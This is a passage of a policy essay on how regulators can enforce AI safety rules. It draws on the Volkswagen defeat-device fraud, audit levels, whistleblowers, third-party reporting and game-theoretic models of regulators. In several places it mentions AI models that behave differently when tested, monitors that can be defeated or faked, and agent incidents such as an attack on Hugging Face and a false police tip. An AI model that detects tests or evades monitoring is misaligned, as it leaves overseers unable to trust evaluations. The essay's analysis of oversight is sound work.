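Singh and colleagues suggest two compromises. One is to ban the blends as well. A service that scores 100 and 60 and one that scores 60 and 100 both break the two-group rule, and a blend of the two scores 80 and 80. To exclude every such blend, the regulator would have to require an average above 80, so an honest model that scored 75 for both groups would have to leave the market. The other is to regulate something simpler, such as the average accuracy of the two groups. A rule requiring an average above 60 is convex, but Model A passes it with 70 despite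 serving the second group badly.

The mathematics can work in practice when the regulator can describe what it wants to ban. The researchers tested it on software that sorts pictures of birds into land birds and water birds. In the training pictures, 95 per cent of the water birds appeared against water, so a model could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The regulator charged a fee of 15 and capped earnings at 250. After the first 300 samples, the licence of a model trained to avoid this shortcut grew to the cap, while an ordinary model never earned back its fee. But the researchers built the banned set from a known bad model and random guessing, whereas nobody could write down every pattern of answers that would reveal a dangerous capability.

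The theorem assumes that providers maximise expected profit regardless of risk and don't coordinate with one another. It also assumes that each provider knows its own evidence distribution before deciding whether to enter. The guarantee covers only what providers expect at that point, so one that breaks the rule and enters anyway may still profit by chance. The test results must also come from the behaviour the rule covers.

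These assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. A developer that doesn't know what its model can do can't work out whether a licence is worth buying, and if the model behaves differently under test, the regulator sees the wrong distribution. The theorem therefore shows that some rules can't be enforced this way even under favourable conditions, but a rule that passes the convexity test may still fail on a real developer.

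### Volkswagen and the wrong measurement

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how a company can cheat for years under a law with clear limits, official tests and severe penalties. American law limited how much nitrogen oxide, a pollutant, a car could emit, and banned "defeat devices", which switch off or bypass emission controls. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that turned the controls fully on only when it recognised an official test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

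The company had good reason to know this was illegal. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for Congress, lists similar cases going back to the 1970s, including a 1973 accusation against Volkswagen itself. In 1998 Honda paid $267 million and Ford $7.8 million to settle such cases.

Manufacturers had to test cars already on the road, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Neither programme found a problem, because rigged cars gave the same results as compliant ones in standard tests. More tests of the same kind would have produced more false passes. The European Union, which relied more heavily on government testing before sale, also missed the fraud.

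Outsiders found the problem while investigating a different question. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving. It hired a West Virginia University team to test three cars on the road and in the laboratory between March and May 2013. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, met the standard, so it was achievable.

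The ICCT told the EPA, California's air regulator and Volkswagen about the results. Volkswagen blamed a software problem and in December 2014 announced a voluntary recall. On September 3, 2015, its engineers admitted to the California regulator that they had used a defeat device, according to a timeline by the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). The admission came almost two and a half years after the first road tests, even though the measurements showed a huge discrepancy.

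In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. That is about $7,300 for each affected car sold in the United States, on top of earlier settlements worth billions. If the company had put its chance of getting caught at 5 per cent, the expected penalty would have been only about $365 per car. Nobody outside the company knows what chance it assumed, but the history of undetected cheating would have encouraged a low estimate.

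A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its tests. An AI regulator could likewise vary its tests so that a developer can't prepare for a fixed one. But the road test that exposed Volkswagen worked because researchers could get ordinary cars and measure their exhaust. No single instrument measures everything an AI model could do, and a developer may use its most capable model only inside the company.

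The two cases also differ in intent. Somebody at Volkswagen wrote the software to recognise the test, so investigators could eventually get a confession. An AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company planning it. Nobody would then have anything to confess, and the developer could be as unaware of the behaviour as the regulator.

### What a regulator can still enforce

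A regulator that can't tell whether a model has a capability can still check what the developer did to find out. It can require a set number of attempts, a minimum amount of computing power and a fixed way of scoring cheating. *The Evaluation Differential* argues that developers should narrow their safety claims when there is evidence that models behave differently in tests. For example, "our model cannot do this" could become "our model failed in 500 attempts with this much computing power and these tools, and we checked the records for signs that it had recognised the test." The second statement is less reassuring, but an investigator can check whether it is true.

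The fines become manageable too. Suppose inspectors catch half of the developers that skip a required test and wrongly fine one in a hundred of those that ran it. A fine of just over $204 million is then enough to deter a developer that would gain $100 million by skipping the test.

Records make this kind of enforcement possible. A developer can keep the original transcripts, the settings of each test and the exact version of the model, and the law can punish it for destroying them. If researchers later discover a new form of cheating, they can rescore the old tests. Because METR knew which attempts involved cheating, it could give three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it could not have calculated from the final score alone.

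A regulator can also compare a developer's statements with one another. If a company tells customers that its agent can do a week's work without supervision, and tells the regulator that the same agent can't work independently for long, the regulator knows that at least one of the statements is misleading, even if it can't tell which. Comparison is less useful when the developer uses vague words or defines "independently" differently in each document, and the regulator can't use it to detect a false claim that the company makes consistently to everyone.

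Supporters could argue that enforcing procedures is enough. Most developers that cut corners will do so by skipping tests, ignoring results or misreporting them, all of which leaves evidence. A developer that has to search thoroughly and record what it finds will also make fewer honest mistakes. This argument is strong, but it assumes that the procedures work.

Suppose penalties are so effective that all 100 developers run the required test and report the result truthfully. Sixty of their models are safe and 40 are not. The test passes 57 of the safe models and 12 of the unsafe ones. A model that passes then has an 83 per cent chance of being safe (57 out of 69), which is too low for someone who needs to be 90 per cent sure. To reach 90 per cent, the test could pass no more than 6 of the 40 unsafe models. To reach 99 per cent, it would have to catch all 40. A bigger fine wouldn't change any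 of these numbers, because every developer is already obeying the law.

Enforced procedures may still lead to better tests over time. If developers keep honest records, researchers can learn which models passed a test and later proved dangerous, and correct the test. This works for failures that are common and limited, as most of the agent incidents in 2026 were, but it works poorly for a capability that could cause a catastrophe the first time anyone used it.

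Lawmakers can partly avoid the problem by making safeguards depend on something a regulator can observe. They could require strong protection against theft for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, whatever its developer says about its capabilities. A regulator can check the protection, and the developer gains nothing by claiming that its model is harmless. But some of those models will be harmless, and their developers will have to pay for unnecessary protection. Like SB 53, such a rule would miss dangerous models trained with less computing power.

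## Ways to make hidden violations more likely to surface

A regulator that can't see a violation may still learn of it from somebody who can. An auditor may discover that a developer switched off a promised monitor, an employee may report it, or the owner of a hacked server may complain. Each source raises the detection probability *p* but may also raise the false sanction rate *q*.

Suppose auditors expose 20 per cent of violations, employees 10 per cent and victims 5 per cent, all independently. Together they expose about 32 per cent. Suppose each group also wrongly accuses 1 per cent of honest developers. If the regulator fines everyone who is accused, the chance that an honest developer is fined, *q*, is about 3 per cent. The fine must then exceed $349 million to deter a violation worth $100 million, and an honest developer's expected loss is about $10 million.

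The regulator does better to treat an accusation as a reason to investigate. If its investigators confirm 90 per cent of true accusations and 10 per cent of false ones, the minimum fine hardly changes, at $355 million, but an honest developer's expected loss is only about $1 million. This works less well if the sources aren't independent, because auditors and employees who rely on the same faulty logs will miss the same violations.

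### The case for "trust but verify"

In their 2025 report, which was California's official advice, Bommasani and colleagues recommended collecting evidence from several such sources through whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation, and more public information. They also recommended a system for reporting harm after release, because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious accident. They drew on the history of consumer products and energy to argue that the state can use an industry's expertise and still have outsiders check its claims.

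The November 2026 Carnegie report by Ziosi and others develops the argument into a guide to implementing SB 53. Policymakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Under "trust but verify", companies design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies check what the companies say, and legislators use the results to write better rules.

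This is a good way to write rules for a technology that changes every few months, but SB 53 requires neither audits nor government tests, so it relies much more on trust than on verification. The Carnegie report says that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The report's argument therefore supports a stronger law than SB 53.

### How far inside an auditor can get

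Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditors can see and how little they have to take on trust. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are small compared with a frontier developer's revenue.

| Level of assurance | Access | Rough cost | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks or months with one system, mostly by sending it questions; some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety policies | Anything the company hides; differences between documents and practice |
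| 2. Moderate | Several months; part of the model's internal workings, sample logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sloppiness; selective reporting of good results | Secret systems; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to models, records and staff | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
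| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat |

To check the claim "we monitor our agents", an auditor at the first level would read the monitoring policy and interview a few key people. At the second level, the auditor would also sample the logs and check whether staff had followed up suspicious cases. At the third level, the auditor could watch the monitoring continuously, and at the fourth level would consider whether the company had forged the logs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected the second level to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if companies and governments soon invested enough.

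Developers run many models at once, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product, so a favourable report on the best-behaved model is weak evidence about the others or the company as a whole. An auditor who had examined only OpenAI's public products last summer would have missed the internal model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Audits also go out of date. A developer can change a model's tools or loosen a filter a week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions its conclusions depend on, and to expire when those conditions change. Automatic monitoring could alert the auditors to a change, but there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

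### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who reports bad news. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. The six AI companies that have promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by December 31 will face the same conflict of interest.

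An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the audit arrangement matters. Heavily polluting factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution three times a year. The rules barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strip inaccurate auditors of their licences. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

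For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

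Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers who checked found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit, and the reform cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. For every 100 readings above the limit that the engineers found, auditors reported about 35 under the old system and about 86 under the new one.

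Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they also reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. Factories' pollution fell by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator already imposed heavy penalties, having cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the factories in the year before the study, but these penalties worked better once it had reliable evidence.

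Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher pay alone wouldn't stop a factory from bribing its auditor, and repeat measurements would help less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find work. A legislature that adopted only the cheapest part might therefore see little benefit.

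An AI regulator could copy the whole Gujarat scheme by charging developers a levy, assigning auditors from an approved list, and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay for the audits, since insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, but recommend more research before anyone settles on a method. The comparison with Gujarat is limited because the engineers there knew what to measure and could measure the same chimney again. Repeating a misleading AI test would not expose the error, since two honest auditors would reach the same wrong conclusion.

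### Government testers

A government can test models itself. Its testers may have secret information about weapons that no private firm could obtain, and legislators can give them the power to demand access. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems in models before release, and that developers then fixed them.

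However, developers took part voluntarily and could decide how much access to give. Testing is also expensive. In late 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and CAISI had far less. Even a well-funded institute can get a misleading result, because a model may behave differently when tested or need more computing power than the testers allow.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire specialists and adapt to new models quickly enough to do most of the auditing themselves. They prefer private auditors under a public body that approves their standards and can revoke their accreditation. They also want to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. But a government with no experts of its own would have trouble recognising a bad audit. Governments need at least enough staff to repeat some of the auditors' tests, as the engineers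 did in Gujarat.

### Employees who know

An employee may already know something that an auditor would take months to find, such as an internal test result that contradicts a public claim. Whistleblowers are therefore the best source of evidence about deliberate lies. Relying on them costs the state little, but whistleblowers may lose their jobs, their friends and valuable shares.

The chance that somebody speaks up depends on how many people know and can report safely. If three engineers know that a monitor is off and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 14 per cent. With 30 such engineers it is 79 per cent, though the true figure may be lower because people often wait for someone else to act. The chance falls if the company tells fewer people or the law protects fewer of them.

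SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices a disabled monitor may not qualify.

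*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility for protection and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. California's general labour law already protects employees in any job who report suspected violations of the law to the authorities, so "illusion" is too strong. The gap is more serious when a danger breaks no law, because an engineer outside the risk team who warns the state about it has much weaker protection.

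Legislators could protect everyone who works on a model, including contractors, from retaliation and pay for useful information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in cases above $1 million. Under SB 53, a similar share of the maximum penalty for one violation would be at most $300,000, which might not tempt an engineer whose shares are worth millions. Rewards also attract mistaken and malicious reports, so the regulator should confirm reports before punishing anyone.

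### Victims, suppliers and other outsiders

Victims such as Hugging Face don't depend on the developer's goodwill, and their complaints cost the regulator almost nothing. But they can report a failure only after it has affected them, and like the Philadelphia police who received Claude's false tip, they may not know who was responsible. A public office would help by collecting these reports and requiring developers to check them against their agents' logs.

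Some outside organisations have records of what a developer did before anything went wrong. A cloud company knows how much computing power it sold the developer, and a testing organisation knows when it received a model. If they had to send this information directly to the regulator, a developer that lied about it would risk being caught.

Tax authorities have relied on the same idea for decades, and a Danish experiment shows how well it works. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authorities thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The audits let the researchers compare income that an employer, bank or other third party also reported with income that only the taxpayer reported.

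NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary of the working paper, reports that people evaded tax on about 37 per cent of self-reported income, compared with between 0.2 and 0.9 per cent of income that third parties also reported. Self-reported income made up only 5 per cent of total income but 87 per cent of the evasion that auditors detected.

People who want to cheat may choose work whose income nobody else reports, but the difference is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it. In the second year, the authorities told randomly chosen taxpayers that their chance of an audit was zero, 50 or 100 per cent. The threat of an audit led people to declare more self-reported income, as deterrence theory predicts. Kleven and colleagues concluded that Danes pay their taxes mainly because third-party reporting makes cheating difficult, and that moral reluctance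 matters less.

Most AI safety claims resemble income that only the taxpayer reports. Legislators could change this for claims about computing power, outside tests and release dates by requiring reports from third parties that have matching records. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to report on it, although chip suppliers and electricity companies know something about the size of those centres. Third-party reporting wouldn't work for claims about what a model can't do, because no third party has a record of that.

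Independent researchers can also test public products as ordinary customers. They may catch failures that an invited auditor wouldn't, because the company doesn't know which customers to treat differently. But some of these tests break the company's terms of use, and the researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "safe harbor", a legal protection for evaluators who test in good faith.

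### Records for a later test

A claim that nobody can test today may become testable in three years. Sports authorities already retest athletes' old samples when methods for detecting drugs improve, and they can keep a sample for up to ten years. If a developer has kept its models and test records, investigators can likewise use better methods to re-examine an old claim.

Suppose a false claim is worth $100 million to a developer and the chance of detecting it now is 2 per cent. Ignoring the chance of fining a developer by mistake, a fine must exceed $5 billion to deter the claim. Now suppose a better test will have a 50 per cent chance of exposing the claim in three years. If the developer discounts future losses at 20 per cent a year, a dollar in three years is worth about 58 cents today, so the fine only has to exceed $346 million. If the developer also thinks there is a 30 per cent chance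 that it will be bankrupt or out of the regulator's reach by then, the fine must exceed $494 million.

The law has to preserve the threat of punishment as well as the evidence. The time limit for bringing a case must be longer than the wait for a better test that could reveal the violation, and a company that might not survive that long could set aside money in advance to pay penalties. Executives may care little about a fine imposed after they have sold their shares, unless the company can reclaim their bonuses.

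A developer could also alter its records. The regulator could detect this if the developer calculated a short code from each file, known as a cryptographic hash, and sent it the code on the day it made the claim. The code reveals nothing useful about the file, but even a tiny change to the file would produce a different code, so the regulator could confirm years later that nobody had edited the record. This doesn't prove that the record was complete. Brundage and colleagues propose to look for missing records by accounting for a company's computing power. If a company used far more than its recorded training and tests required, auditors would ask what it did with the rest.

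Later tests can also be unfair to honest developers. If a model fails a test invented in 2029, that doesn't show that its developer lied in 2026. To keep *q* low, the state should punish a developer only if the developer's records show that it knew of the problem, or would have known if it had run the tests it promised.

Delayed penalties work poorly for the worst dangers. If a model helps someone cause a catastrophe in its first year, a better test in its third year comes too late to prevent it. A developer that expects AI to transform the world within two years may also give little thought to a fine that is three years away.

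### Making the developer prove it

The state could also require a developer to prove that its claim is true, so that the state would not have to prove it false. This can raise *q* as much as it raises *p*.

Suppose investigators look into 100 developers that broke a rule and 100 that kept it. The evidence indicates guilt for 15 violators and, mistakenly, for one honest developer. It clears 5 violators and 19 honest developers, and is inconclusive for the other 80 in each group. If the state has the burden of proof, it fines none of these 160, so *p* is 0.15 and *q* is 0.01. If developers have the burden, the state fines all 160, so *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.81. The difference between *p* and *q* is 0.14 in both cases, so the fine must still exceed $714 million to deter a violation worth $100 million. But at that fine, shifting the burden to developers raises an honest developer's expected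 loss from $7 million to $579 million.

The change helps only if it leads honest developers to produce evidence that cheats can't. Suppose honest developers open their logs, and the number of inconclusive cases among them falls from 80 to 10. Then *q* falls to 0.11 while *p* stays at 0.95, so a fine of $119 million is enough, and an honest developer expects to lose $13 million. Inconclusive cases might well fall this much if the claim is that agents had a working monitor in March. Such a drop is much less likely if the claim is that a model can't help make a weapon, because even a developer with a harmless model can't prove that.

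For claims about what a model can do, the regulator could refuse permission to release the model until the developer makes a convincing case for its claim, instead of fining the developer for not proving something that can't be proved. An honest developer would lose time and some business. The public would lose the use of some harmless models, and the regulator would need experts who could judge the case.

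Lawmakers can also shift the burden of proof on a single question, as SB 53 does when an employee sues over retaliation. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar approach to auditors' access, with an independent arbiter for disputes. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, auditors should assume that the evidence is unfavourable. A company with nothing to hide can avoid that assumption by opening its files.

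### Secrets, security and scarce experts

Developers can reasonably object that auditors would learn trade secrets, particularly if the same auditors also worked for a rival. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and outside security testers. In a merger, a "clean team" can study sensitive documents without taking part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work the same way, publishing a summary and giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, the regulator.

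Security is a harder problem, because every additional person with access to a model's weights gives a spy another way to steal them. Auditors can work on the company's premises, on computers that it supplies and monitors. Secure hardware may also let them test a model without seeing it, and without the company seeing the test. The non-profit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Until it works on larger systems, auditors should get access to weights only when they need it to check a claim. They don't need it to check, for example, whether a monitor was running in March.

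A shortage of experts may limit audits more than secrecy does. Brundage and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Many others who know the subject own shares in the companies they would have to examine. Strict independence rules would exclude some of the best candidates, but looser rules would make the results less credible. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks under supervision.

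Few people work in this field, as the Carnegie report's list of contributors shows. Since working on the report, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they don't make its arguments wrong, but they show why an audit system needs rules about how soon people can move between companies and their inspectors. Regulators can also save scarce specialists for the questions that need them, because ordinary auditors and security firms can check whether a company ran a test on the date it gave or followed up an alarm.

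### Which claims each method can reach

| Method | Procedure: "we ran this test" | Protection: "we monitor our agents" | Capability: "our model cannot do this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent audit** | Yes, from logs and interviews | Yes, if auditors can also try to defeat the monitor | Can disprove it, but not prove it |
| **Government testing** | Only if testers can also see the company's records | Yes, for the systems they receive | Can disprove it, sometimes with secret knowledge |
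| **Whistleblowers** | Yes | Yes, including monitors that exist only on paper | Only if somebody inside knows it is false |
| **Victims and other third parties** | Yes, if they took part or have matching records | Usually only after the monitor fails | Usually only after the model does it |
| **Stored records** | Yes, if they are complete | Yes, for whether the monitor was running | Perhaps later, with a better test |
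| **Burden of proof on the developer** | Works well, because honest developers can keep proof | Works fairly well, though no test covers every attack | Works poorly with fines; can justify delaying release |

A regulator that used all six methods could make it hard to lie about procedures and risky to lie about protections. It could also catch a developer that knew its model was dangerous and said otherwise, but employees and records can't reveal a capability that nobody has discovered.

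## Why the regulator needs its own reason to enforce

Every method of exposing violations takes time and money, and a regulator may decide not to use it. New York City, for example, enforced its law on hiring algorithms only weakly. The game between two developers rests on the assumption that the state will impose its penalty. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and makes the regulator a player with its own costs and interests.

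### A game with three populations

The model has many users, developers and regulators. A user either trusts an AI system, which here means using it, or avoids it. A developer complies with the rules or breaks them. A regulator enforces the rules or avoids the effort of doing so. Members of each group copy those who do better, so more successful choices spread.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
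| *x* | Share of users who trust | 0.8 |
| *y* | Share of developers that comply | 0.6 |
| *z* | Share of regulators that enforce | 0.8 |
| *u* | Punishment for breaking the rules | 1.5 |
| *c_P* | Developer's cost of complying | 0.5 |
| *c_R* | Regulator's cost of enforcing | 0.5 |
| *v* | Regulator's cost of punishing a developer | 0.5 |

Alalawi and colleagues used these costs and this punishment in their simulations, but the three shares are an arbitrary starting point. Suppose also that a user gains 4 from safe AI and loses 4 from unsafe AI, and that a developer earns 4 when somebody uses its product. A regulator also receives 4 when somebody uses AI. This funding, *b_R*, could come from a tax on sales.

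A developer always pays the cost of complying, but it escapes a punishment only if a user adopts its product and a regulator enforces the rules. Complying therefore pays only if

*u* × *x* × *z* > *c_P*

In the example, the left side is 0.96 and the right side is 0.5, so compliance spreads. Trusting is the better choice as long as more than half of developers comply, so at 60 per cent compliance trust spreads too. This is Coleman's rule again, with *y* as the chance that a claim is true.

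The trouble starts with the regulator. It receives its funding whenever people use AI, whether or not it does its job, so what it gains by enforcing is

−*c_R* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*

Enforcing lowers the regulator's payoff by *c_R*, and by a further *v* whenever it has to punish somebody. In the example the total change is −0.66. The change is negative for any values of *x* and *y*, so regulators gradually stop enforcing. If 80 per cent of users still trust, developers start to stop complying once fewer than 42 per cent of regulators enforce. When fewer than half of developers comply, users leave, and the model ends with no trust, no compliance and no enforcement.

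A fine a hundred times larger would only delay this. Developers would keep complying until fewer than 0.5 per cent of regulators enforced, but enforcement would eventually fall below that level. The size of the fine, *u*, does not enter into regulators' own calculation, so no fine produces lasting compliance in this version of the model.

Users carry on using unsafe AI if it is still worth a little to them, even after everyone else has stopped making an effort. Heavy use of AI is therefore poor evidence that regulation works.

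Penalties were attractive because outsiders could rely on developers without knowing their motives. If the scheme works only when regulators have good motives, outsiders have the same problem with regulators. Many public officials surely value doing the job properly at more than 1 in these units, and they would always enforce, since enforcing never costs more than *c_R* + *v*. But Alalawi and colleagues are partly thinking of private audit firms, which have profits to protect.

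### Paying regulators for each catch

A government could pay regulators a bounty, *B*, for each violator they catch. Enforcing then brings

−*c_R* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*B* − *v*)

With a bounty of 2 and every user trusting, a regulator gains from enforcing as long as more than a third of developers break the rules. When fewer do, it catches too few to cover its costs and does better by stopping. Developers notice, violations rise, and enforcement becomes profitable again. In some of Alalawi and colleagues' simulations, compliance and enforcement cycled this way while users kept trusting. With these numbers, the cycle centers on a point where two thirds of developers comply and one third of regulators enforce. That is enough compliance to make trust worthwhile for users who could lose as much as they gain, but not for users who could lose more than twice what they gain.

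A bigger bounty narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With a bounty of 50.5, a regulator gains from enforcing until only 1 per cent of developers cheat. If nobody cheats, the regulator earns no bounty and loses 0.5 by enforcing. The official in Törbel who kept half of each fine had the same incentive.

(Alalawi and colleagues also list as stable, under some conditions, a state in which everyone trusts and complies while nobody enforces. Their own equations contradict this. Without enforcement, a developer that cuts corners saves *c_P* and risks nothing.)

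The starting point also matters. If fewer than a third of users trust the product, a bounty of 2 can't make enforcement worthwhile for regulators even when every developer cheats, because regulators in the model collect the bounty only when somebody uses the product. In other simulations, with 100 members in each group and some random copying, the bounty increased compliance only where unsafe AI still had some value to users. Where unsafe AI was harmful, trust never developed. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), which models AI companies, users and government regulators, reports a worse result for weak incentives. With small rewards and punishments, all 64 starting points led to the same non-cooperative outcome.

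A government could maintain the bounty's incentive by planting violations. It might hide a capability in a model, give the model to evaluators, and pay them for finding it. If one case in eight were a plant and each find brought the evaluator 5, enforcing would bring 0.625 at a cost of 0.5 even when every real developer complied. The government would also learn how often its evaluators miss violations. But evaluators might become good at finding planted faults and stay bad at finding real ones.

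### Users who watch the regulator

The other remedy relies on the public. Suppose users can see whether a regulator has a good record, and trust AI only if it does. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses the funding that comes with adoption, and the model changes in the one place where the bounty failed:

| Version of the model | Regulator's gain from enforcing | Gain when everyone trusts and complies |
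|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −*c_R* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v* | −*c_R* |
| Bounty | −*c_R* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*B* − *v*) | −*c_R* |
| Users watch the record | −*c_R* + *b_R* × *x* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*B* − *v*) | *b_R* − *c_R* |

With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, a regulator gains 3.5 by continuing to enforce when everyone complies, even without a bounty. Full trust, compliance and enforcement can then last if the punishment exceeds the cost of complying and the funding exceeds the cost of enforcing. In the simulations with 100 members in each group, this worked at every level of bounty, whether or not unsafe AI was harmful.

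Alalawi and colleagues also raised the cost of enforcing in their model to 5, more than the funding at stake. When unsafe AI was harmful, trust, compliance and enforcement then never developed. When unsafe AI still had some value, watchful users adopted less AI than trusting users because they avoided products that no regulator could afford to check.

The remedy also depends on the regulator losing something when people stop trusting it. Funding the regulator through a tax on sales would have that effect, but a fixed grant from the legislature wouldn't, unless legislators cut it when the regulator performed badly.

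### Language models as players, and users who check for themselves

Two follow-up studies share several researchers with the original. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) kept the original payoffs but had language models play the three roles. Some games used OpenAI's GPT-4o and others used Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. Both models are now well out of date.

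In single games, GPT-4o mostly refused to trust when it had no information about the regulator's record. It trusted and complied more when users could condition their trust on that record, even when enforcement was expensive. Mistral Large was fairly cooperative without the information, but with it the usual outcome was no trust, no compliance and no enforcement, even when enforcement was cheap. Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral's cooperation dipped and then recovered.

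Two models given identical payoffs reached opposite results, so the experiment is better evidence about those models than about regulators. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models mixed the payoffs with attitudes from their training data. The result would matter more if a government let AI agents help decide when to enforce, because its policy might then depend on which company's model it had bought.

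Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, redefine trust as checking less often. In their model, a user deals with the same developer repeatedly and can pay to check whether its product is safe. Some users never check, some always do, and others check every time until they have seen three safe results in a row, then check only a quarter of the time.

In one set of simulations, making AI safe reduced a developer's payoff by 0.5, while the punishment for unsafe AI reduced it by only 0.1, so the law alone gave developers no reason to comply. Each sale was worth 4, and each developer and user met ten times. With a user who never checked, an unsafe developer averaged 3.9 a round and a safe one 3.5. A user who checked bought from an unsafe developer only once, which lowered that developer's average to 0.39. If everyone initially buys, an unsafe developer does better than a safe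 one only when more than about 89 per cent of users have stopped checking, so a minority who still check can protect the rest.

That protection disappears when the cost of checking is high. When the cost was low, developers in the simulations soon all complied. At a cost of 0.5 per check, compliance rose and collapsed in cycles because users checked less once products seemed safe. At a cost of 1, most users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and the users then gave up on AI.

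Bashir and colleagues find that safe AI can remain in wide use even when nobody checks, if the punishment exceeds the cost of safety. But their model assumes that the punishment is imposed, and it doesn't include regulators as players. Penalties can replace checking only if someone has a reason to impose them.

Few customers can check whether a frontier model could help build a weapon. More people can read a regulator's report, and Bashir and colleagues count looking up how regulators audited a system as a form of checking. A clear public record of enforcement makes this kind of checking easier for everyone.

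### When enforcers miss violations

In the original model, an enforcing regulator catches every violator whose product people use. Real regulators don't, and it is easy to add the detection probability *p*. A developer that breaks the rules then expects a punishment of *p* × *u* instead of *u*, so complying pays only if

*p* × *u* × *x* × *z* > *c_P*

If *p* is 0.25 and the punishment is 1.5, a violator expects to lose at most 0.375, which is less than the 0.5 it costs to comply. Developers therefore cut corners even if every user trusts them and every regulator enforces the rules. Compliance is possible only if the punishment exceeds 2. If regulators also punish honest developers with probability *q*, *p* − *q* replaces *p*, as in the calculation of the minimum fine.

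Poor detection also weakens the regulator's incentive to enforce. If the regulator receives a bounty of 2 for each violator it catches, spends 0.5 on punishing them, and catches only a quarter of violators, its expected gain is 0.375 per violator. Enforcing costs 0.5, so the regulator loses by enforcing even if every developer cheats. Legislators can offset a low *p* by raising the fine, but this doesn't improve the regulator's incentive unless they raise its reward too.

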